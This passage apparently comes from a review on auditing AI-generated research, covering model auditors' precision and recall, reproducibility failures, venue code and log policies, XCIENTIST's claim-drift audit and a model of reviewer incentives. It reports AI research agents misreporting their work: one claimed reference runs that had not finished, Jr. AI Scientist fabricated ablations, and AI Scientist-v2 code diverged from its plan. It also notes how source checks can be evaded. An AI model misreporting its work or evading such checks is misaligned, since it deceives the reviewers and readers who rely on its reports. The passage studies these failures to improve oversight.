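The human reanalyses missed the published effect by more than 0.05 in 72% of the studies, so a miss of that size is poor evidence of a mistake. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which people to exclude or which other factors to adjust for, and those choices change the result. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 met the strict 0.05 tolerance slightly more often than Claude, at 34% and 31%, and reached the paper's conclusion about as often as Claude did.

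The 80% agreement doesn't measure how well the model detects false claims, because the claims were the papers' own and a program that always answered "supported" would have agreed with nearly all of them. The study also doesn't show whether the model or the paper was wrong when they disagreed.

Some of the model's errors were obvious. In nine runs, it ran one statistical test but labelled the result as coming from another, which turned a modest figure into an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. Holtdirk and colleagues caught these errors because they inspected every effect above 10. That check would have missed an error that changed an effect from 0.3 to 0.5.

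Giving the model more information about the method made little difference. It came within 0.05 of the published effect in 22% of studies when it had only the abstract, and in 24% when it had the whole paper. It apparently chose its analysis based mainly on the claim and the data. An auditor meant to check whether a study was done as described would have to follow the description more closely.

### Mismatches that an auditor overlooks

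Comparing a paper with its own code leaves less room for reasonable disagreement. The best models tested by Baumgärtner and Gurevych found 46.7% of the known mismatches. To measure precision, the researchers also checked the models' other findings on 20 papers by hand and added the valid ones to the list of known mismatches, bringing the total to 129.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
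| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

Nearly all of Gemini's findings were right, but it missed more than half of the mismatches. The true recall of all three models is probably lower than measured, because the list can't include mismatches that neither the models nor earlier readers had found. One of Gemini's few false alarms relied on a formula reproduced from memory of a different paper.

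The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper describes, probably because an auditor can look for each step in turn. They had more trouble with steps that appear only in the code, since an auditor then has to decide which of many unmentioned details matter.

Some of the recall may also come from the models having seen the papers in training. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the papers and supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they had with both. Project documentation, which often summarises the paper, may explain part of this, but most models also did worst on the newest papers. A freshly generated AI paper can't be in the training data, so an auditor may do worse on it than these figures suggest.

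### Catching more faults by flagging more work

An auditor can raise its recall just by flagging more work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, therefore measured both recall and the share of sound work flagged, using a system called CrossAudit in which ordinary programs check whatever fixed rules can settle and a model reads the rest. That model comes from a different company than the model that wrote the work.

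Dong first tested GPT-5.6 Terra as an auditor of short, general-purpose Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each program had visible and hidden tests. A program counted as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, which excluded the easy faults. The auditor flagged 10.7% of the 110 defective programs when it read each one once, and 30.0% when it read each one eight times and any serious objection counted.

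For scientific code, Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, with tests written by scientists. The auditor did not see the tests. Its first instructions presented the whole research problem as the task, although each program solved only one step, so it sometimes objected that correct code did not solve the rest of the problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to ask only about the step.

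| Material | Readings per program | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code, one model | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, three models together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, one step given as the task | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, one step given as the task | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

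The new instructions nearly halved the false alarms on the same programs. The last two rows show that repeated reading can do more harm than good. Seven extra readings caught another 11% of the defective programs but flagged another 16% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were defective, about 26% of the flags would be correct after one reading and 18% after eight.

Smaller changes also had large effects. When Dong added one sentence telling an auditor of general code to look for what the visible tests do not cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

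Which of two models flags more defective programs can depend on what counts as a flag. After eight readings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had raised a serious objection to only about 4% of the defective programs, far fewer than GPT-5.6 Terra. When minor objections also counted, Sonnet flagged 59.1% and Terra 34.5%. Sonnet had commented on many of the defective programs but rarely rated the problem as serious enough to block them.

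These figures probably include some errors in the benchmarks. Two models judged that 44 of 57 overlooked defects in the general code concerned behaviour that the instructions did not specify. SciCode also contains tests that reject correct solutions. Models did all the rating in Dong's study, and one of them had also designed the experiments.

### Errors that agree with each other

Dong's test on reported results shows what a model can add to an ordinary program. It used 74 small projects, each with code, a run log, a results file and a report, along with a copy of each project containing one added fault. In 49 copies the report, results file and log disagreed, and in the other 25 the same wrong number appeared in all three.

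A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 errors in which the number matched its source. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one project, the code implied a value of 1 and the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were correct only by luck, because they rested on wrong calculations.

The program raised no false alarms on the 74 clean projects, while the model flagged 12. Dong read the 12 objections and found that 4 were wrong. The other 8 were correct, because Dong had made mistakes in building those projects. Researchers who don't check the flags on supposedly clean projects can therefore blame the auditor for their own errors.

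An auditor can work out answers by hand for small projects like these, but not for a number that depends on days of training. Dong found a similar limit in tables of 120 rows. The model detected many wrong units. In one table, where an average radius had been converted to another unit, it argued that three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6. But it detected none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled.

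A rule-based program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112. Of the 140 clean tables, the program flagged none and the model flagged 4. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Dong also tested as an auditor, flagged 67 of the 140 faulty tables, often after misstating something as simple as the number of rows.

### Why a failed rerun is weak evidence

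An auditor that runs the code avoids some of these mistakes but has to interpret failures unrelated to the claim. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents to write 100 software projects each and to include everything needed to run the code on a clean machine. Only 205 of the 300 projects (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, the usual language of machine learning, and 44.0% for Java.

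Missing packages, the best-known cause, accounted for only 10 of the 95 failures. Another 50 came from bugs in the code, such as wrong file paths, and 16 projects were too malformed to process. The remaining causes included conflicts between package versions. Debugging a failed project by hand took 15 minutes on average. The projects were general programs such as web servers. The study did not test whether their output was correct, so it shows only how often an auditor may be unable to start.

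Even a complete list of packages may not be enough to recreate the original conditions. Vangala and colleagues found that a Python project that declares 3 packages typically loads about 37, because packages depend on other packages. If the researchers didn't record the versions, a later installation may use different ones and give a different result.

Hardware can also affect the result of a rerun. A program may need more memory than the auditor's machine has, and an auditor who shrinks the experiment is no longer running the same one. Claims about speed depend on the machine used. Different graphics processors can add numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that sometimes grow during training, though changing the random seed can affect the score more than these differences do.

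Finally, the auditor may run out of time or money. Holtdirk and colleagues stopped each run after 100 messages or $5, which may explain some of the studies without a usable result. A run that stops early isn't evidence against the claim, but a pass-or-fail record would not distinguish it from one that finished and gave a different number.

How strongly a failed rerun suggests that a claim is false depends on how often reruns of true claims fail. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and reruns fail for 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, reruns fail for 90 false claims and 270 true ones, so a claim whose rerun fails has a 25% chance of being false. If the auditor repairs the set-up first, so that reruns fail for only 5% of true claims, that chance rises to 67%. Spending 15 minutes on repairs before drawing any conclusion is therefore worthwhile.

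Reruns can also wrongly pass a result. In Dong's test, rerunning the code missed four of the planted errors because the correct answers were close to zero. The comparison used a common default tolerance, which accepts any small enough difference, even if one number is a thousand times the other.

### Which verdicts need a person

A verdict can stand alone if an ordinary program can confirm it and it claims no more than the program tested. For example, a program can confirm that a file is missing, that a table disagrees with the results file it cites, or that a script stops with a certain error. If the table and file disagree, the verdict should report only the mismatch, because the check doesn't show which is wrong or how the difference arose. Dong's two rule-based programs raised no false alarms on 74 and 140 clean items, respectively, but their true false-alarm rates could be as high as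 about 4% and 2%.

A person should confirm any accusation of fabrication, even from an auditor as precise as FabScore. Experts rejected 2 of the 144 fabrications it reported in the papers they checked. A person should also decide whether a difference between paper and code matters, and whether a failed rerun is evidence against the claim. Overall grades need human review too, because two AI judges disagreed on 8 of 30 integrity verdicts in the benchmark of follow-up papers.

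A reader can check the claim about submission 213's evaluation script in a minute because the audit gives the file and line, but the word HIGH gives them little to check. For claims about the outside world, such as whether a model or dataset exists, the auditor should look up the answer and cite the source.

A clean audit is not enough to approve a paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed faults more serious than false alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm but has no reason to look for a fault that nobody reported. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors could adjust their submissions to pass an automated check without improving the research, and Dong notes that someone could evade a source check by writing the same false number everywhere.

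Editors can still use audits to decide which papers to read first. They can estimate how many faults the auditor misses by having people check a random sample of the papers that passed.

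## Requiring code and logs from AI authors

An auditor can only check the files that the authors hand over. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper that an AI research system writes. The logs should record the agent's decisions, the code it executed and its intermediate results. They recommend this because they found that an auditor detects far more faults with these files than with the paper alone.

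In a 2025 preprint, Luo and colleagues first proposed requiring code and logs from AI authors. They also said venues should actively audit these files. In the version published in October 2026, they add that a rule would have to allow for storage costs and proprietary systems. They also caution that their own auditor may miss unfamiliar faults because it follows instructions written for particular ones.

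Organisers also need to know which papers the rule covers. NeurIPS does not accept AI agents as authors, so a person has to submit an AI-generated paper under their own name, and the organisers depend on that person to declare how it was made.

### What conferences and journals ask for

NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require it. Ideally the code runs as supplied, and if it can't, authors must explain why, for example because it needs special hardware. They must also complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, though NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files, which include the code. The rules on submitting code don't mention run logs.

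ICLR has similar rules for its 2027 conference, which closed to submissions in September 2026. It encourages authors to submit code and reviewers to look at it, but requires neither. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* does require a statement disclosing whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. Someone submitting a fully AI-generated paper would have to declare most of the work. ICLR treats a substantial falsehood written by a model as the authors' own breach of its code of ethics, and may reject the paper for it. This gives authors a reason to check their papers, but reviewers receive no record to compare the statement with.

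*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes the rules at other venues. ICML, another large machine learning conference, says code availability will count in its decisions, but lets reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary files. VLDB, a database conference, requires code. ASIACCS, a computer security conference, requires either code or a valid reason for leaving it out, and had no process for evaluating code in 2026. The pattern recognition conference ICPR awards a badge for reproducible work, but only examines papers it has already accepted. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* uses checklists and badges, and publishes reports by people who have reproduced its papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, comes closest to a rule on logs, since in 2026 it let authors upload them, mainly to show how much computing they had used.

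Without a requirement, many authors don't share their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked for public code from papers accepted at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that usually 40% to 50% of papers had code, depending on the conference, and that the share fell at all five in 2025. Some links lead to repositories that have been marked "code coming soon" for more than a year.

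### Who records the log

A log recorded by the software that runs the agent is better evidence than notes the agent writes itself. In the benchmark of follow-up papers, one agent wrote that it had run all four of its reference cases, but the first was still running at the time. A venue that collected this agent's notes would have received the same false claim a second time. If the surrounding software had recorded when each program started and finished, its log would have shown only one case in progress.

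Even an automatic record comes from the authors' machine, and they decide what to send. Hicsonmez and colleagues regard any run that only the authors can perform as a weak point. If someone else reproduces a result on their own machine, reviewers no longer have to rely on the authors for that result, but they still have to rely on the authors' account of what else they tried.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
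|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a summary of its work | What the agent claims to have done | Whether it did so |
| The surrounding software records every command and its output | What ran in that session and what it printed | Whether the record is authentic and complete, and whether the experiment was sound |
| A reviewer recalculates the score from saved predictions | That the score follows from the predictions | How the system produced the predictions |
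| An outsider reruns the code | That the code gives the reported result | Whether the method is sound and how many other versions the authors tried |

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit training and test logs for the experiments behind their main claims, and that reviewers rate whether these agree with the paper. Authors would also submit the program's predictions and a short script that calculates the score. For the program that sorts customer comments, this would be a file of 1,000 predicted labels, the correct labels and a script that counts the matches. If 850 match, the reviewer has confirmed the 85% without training anything. Recalculating the score would not reveal whether the program had memorised half the test comments, because the script would still count 850 matches.

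This proposal is narrower than the one by Luo and colleagues, because Hicsonmez and colleagues designed it for machine learning papers in general. It makes logs of ablation studies optional, although these were among the experiments that Jr. AI Scientist made up. It also covers only the experiments that support a claim in the paper, but a checker looking for post-hoc selection needs the discarded runs too.

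A stronger check would have an independent server run the authors' code and write its own report, while a language model inspects the code for results that were not computed. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is unlikely to happen soon, because the server would be expensive and complicated to run securely.

### XCIENTIST

Some developers now build AI research systems to leave records that an outsider can check. ScientistOne, for example, tags each claim with its source before writing the paper. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, which keeps three linked kinds of record from the literature search onwards.

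XCIENTIST's evidence graph stores passages from earlier papers, along with the methods, limitations, datasets and test conditions they describe. The system uses the same entries to propose an idea and to plan the experiment, so a checker can see which passage led to which design choice.

Component records divide each idea into parts and list each part's purpose, source and risks, along with a test that would show whether the part helps. When the system changes a part, the earlier version stays in the record.

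A validation contract for a stage of the work specifies the baseline, the permitted changes, the required files and the checks those files must pass. One group of agents does the work and another inspects it before the next stage begins. Failed checks and repairs remain in the record.

Wang and colleagues built these records to prevent what they call claim drift, in which a claim no longer matches the evidence behind it. In a run of AI Scientist-v2 that they examined, the plan was to add a component to an existing model, but the code replaced the whole model, so the score did not test what was planned. They would not count this as drift if the system had openly changed the plan and rewritten its claims to match.

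They audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three tasks: a memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that incorporate the laws of physics. For each main claim, they asked whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the code implements it, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. They then calculated a claim-drift rate:

claim-drift rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims checked

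XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the nine combinations of task and question, and in each one its rate was lower than every other system's. But a claim counts towards the rate if its evidence is missing, even when nothing contradicts it. Totals across the nine combinations can count a claim more than once, because several of the questions may apply to it.

| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Combined rate |
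|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 8.0% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 51.4% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 64.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 47.5% |

EvoScientist's combined rate is more than six times XCIENTIST's, but their rates of confirmed mismatches are almost the same. Wang and colleagues say that most of the difference comes from unverifiable claims. The audit is therefore good evidence that XCIENTIST's claims are easier to check, but much weaker evidence that they are more often true.

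They also built the system they were testing, and its records follow the same links that the audit examines. The audit had a fixed budget, so the auditors were more likely to miss evidence in an unfamiliar layout. XCIENTIST also had about three times as many claims as each of the others. If its fuller records led the auditors to include more claims that were easy to document, its rate would look better than it should.

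Good records don't replace missing experiments. XCIENTIST's final memory system raised a score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% less text per question. But XCIENTIST hadn't tested some of the memory system's parts separately, so nobody can tell which parts produced the gain. The records show that these tests are missing, and Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the memory system as a whole.

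### Reviewers' time

The most obvious objection to requiring code and logs is that reviewers are already overloaded. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was also reviewing for the conference. ICLR reports that many of these clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated content, though many others were excellent. For 2027, it has limited each person to 20 papers. Authors with no experienced co-author may submit only one.

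Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that their checks take little time. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes on average to check a score with a short script, and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions, according to Liu and colleagues. With one checker per paper, checking them all would take about 1,600 hours with short scripts and up to 19,500 with long ones. Reading every agent's log at fifty hours a paper, as in the study of two research questions, would take nearly a million hours. A rule for AI-generated papers alone would cover only some submissions but would still require more logs than people could read.

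Luo and colleagues expect AI auditors to do most of this reading. A person would still have to check what the auditors flag. The venue would also have to supply the auditors, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submitted code with any language model it has not approved.

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that better AI will not remove the problem. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and skill to discourage many bad ones. AI has reduced the effort of writing papers more than the effort of checking them. Even if the best systems become very reliable, people who only want more publications can keep using worse ones. A better writing system also lets one person produce many more papers, and someone still has to run a checker on each one, even if the checkers improve too.

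Ma therefore wants authors to do more of the work needed for checking. They would submit a "blueprint" with the paper, a diagram of the argument that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. The idea comes from mathematics, where collaborators divide a long proof into small steps that different people can verify. The author would draw the diagram once, and any reader could then check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument from the text.

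Drawing up a good blueprint takes expert judgement, and outside mathematics no program can prove that the evidence supports a claim. For AI-generated papers, a blueprint might add little work for authors, since a system like XCIENTIST keeps similar links as it runs. But a model that misdescribes its experiments could also misdescribe them in a blueprint, so the links would have to lead to files the model did not write.

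### Compute, confidential code and laboratory work

Rerunning a large experiment can cost as much as running it the first time. Reviewers can check logs and saved predictions without a rerun, which is a good argument for requiring them even where reruns are impractical. A venue could then rerun the experiments from a few papers, chosen at random or because their logs looked doubtful.

Hicsonmez and colleagues are unconvinced by the usual commercial reason companies give for withholding their code. They argue that if a paper explains a method well enough for others to rebuild it, secrecy delays them only a little, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. They accept that privacy, licensing and security can be real obstacles, but argue that logs rarely raise these problems.

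That is true of the logs they have in mind, which contain settings and training curves. But an AI agent's complete log includes the code the agent wrote and may include confidential data it read. A venue could let reviewers see such a log in confidence, as NeurIPS does with submitted code, but later readers would then have to trust the reviewers.

A rule requiring code and logs also needs exemptions. Hicsonmez and colleagues would let authors withhold material for reasons such as private data, very large files or a test set held on someone else's server, provided they explain why. The published paper would carry a label showing whether its logs matched it, contradicted it, were inconclusive or were unavailable, so readers could tell an unchecked paper from one that had passed.

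Laboratory research is harder to check this way. Robin, an AI system for finding possible drugs, proposes and analyses experiments that people carry out. A venue could collect Robin's logs and the laboratory's instrument files and rerun the analysis, but it could not rerun the experiment without samples, equipment and perhaps months of work. It could still find from the logs that Robin chose an analysis after seeing the results, but only another laboratory could show that the measurements can be reproduced.

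For work of this kind, Liu and colleagues suggest deciding whether to publish before any results exist. Some journals already do this with Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal promises to publish if the authors follow the plan. An AI checker could compare the finished paper with the plan. Authors would also have less reason to select a flattering result, because publication would no longer depend on the results.

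### A model of what authors and reviewers gain

Submitted logs are little use if reviewers have no reason to open them. Liu and colleagues model such incentives mathematically, treating authors and reviewers as two groups that gradually adopt whatever behavior benefits them more.

Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they design to please reviewers, and exploratory work, which takes more resources and is less certain to be well received. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily spotted signs of quality such as polish or a familiar structure. People and AI systems can use any of these strategies, and both acceptance-oriented and exploratory work can be right or wrong.

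An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus a deduction for the work involved. In the main example, acceptance is worth 1, and the deduction is 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work and 0.2 for exploratory work. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones. These rates are swapped for reviewers who rely on proxies.

| Share of reviews that rely on proxies | Payoff of acceptance-oriented work | Payoff of exploratory work |
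|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors start to prefer work aimed at getting accepted once more than a quarter of reviews are based on proxies, so this shift can begin while most reviews are still careful.

Reviewers weigh the time that proxies save against the value they place on being accurate. The model assumes that acceptance-oriented work adds to their load, for instance because there are more papers. If *x* is the share of authors doing such work and *y* the share of reviews that rely on proxies:

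authors' gain from acceptance-oriented work = −0.1 + 0.4*y*

reviewers' gain from proxy assessment = −0.2 + 0.4*x*

Reviewers therefore switch to proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. Below both thresholds, careful reviewing and exploratory research support each other. Above both, reviewers' use of proxies and authors' acceptance-oriented work reinforce each other, and nobody gains by changing alone. If only one threshold has been crossed, the outcome depends on the starting point and which group adapts faster.

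Liu and colleagues measure scientific value separately from acceptance. They assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6. The conference accepts 65% of submissions in either stable state, but the value per submission is 0.65 with careful reviewing and 0.39 (0.65 × 0.6) with proxies, a 40% loss that nobody could detect from the number of publications.

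That loss depends entirely on valuing an acceptance-oriented paper at 0.6. If the value is 1.2, the proxy state produces more value than the careful one, 0.78 against 0.65, and everyone in the model behaves as before. The model can show how a conference gets stuck with one kind of research and reviewing, but the claim that this kind is worse has to come from outside the model.

Faster writing can change the result even if reviewing gets no worse. If authors can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 instead of 0.45 even when every reviewer is careful, so careful reviewing can't keep them doing exploratory work. Under the same assumptions, the doubled output is worth 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 in total, more than the 0.65 from careful reviewing. This total ignores the effort of checking and reading the extra papers.

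In the main example, an institution would have to pay for careful assessment of more than 75% of submissions to guarantee a return to careful reviewing, or pay reviewers more than 0.2 per careful review, a fifth of what an acceptance is worth to an author. Smaller measures can preserve careful reviewing in a community that already practices it, but may fail to restore it in one that doesn't.

Liu and colleagues did not simulate a rule requiring logs. In their model, its effect would depend on how it changed reviewers' workload. If logs made papers so much easier to check that acceptance-oriented work added less than half as much pressure on reviewers as in the example, careful reviewing would always be the better choice for reviewers, and the proxy state would no longer be stable. But if reviewers had to read the logs in addition to their existing work, the rule could push them towards proxies.

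The two stable states follow mathematically if each group's better choice depends on what the other group does. Authors must gain more from exploratory work when all reviewing is careful, and more from acceptance-oriented work when all reviewing relies on proxies. Reviewers must gain more from careful assessment when all research is exploratory, and more from proxies when all of it is acceptance-oriented. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tested led back to careful reviewing. The thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% are based on illustrative numbers. To predict what a real conference would do, researchers would need to measure how acceptance rates differ between careful and proxy reviewing, and how much effort reviewers give up as their workload grows.
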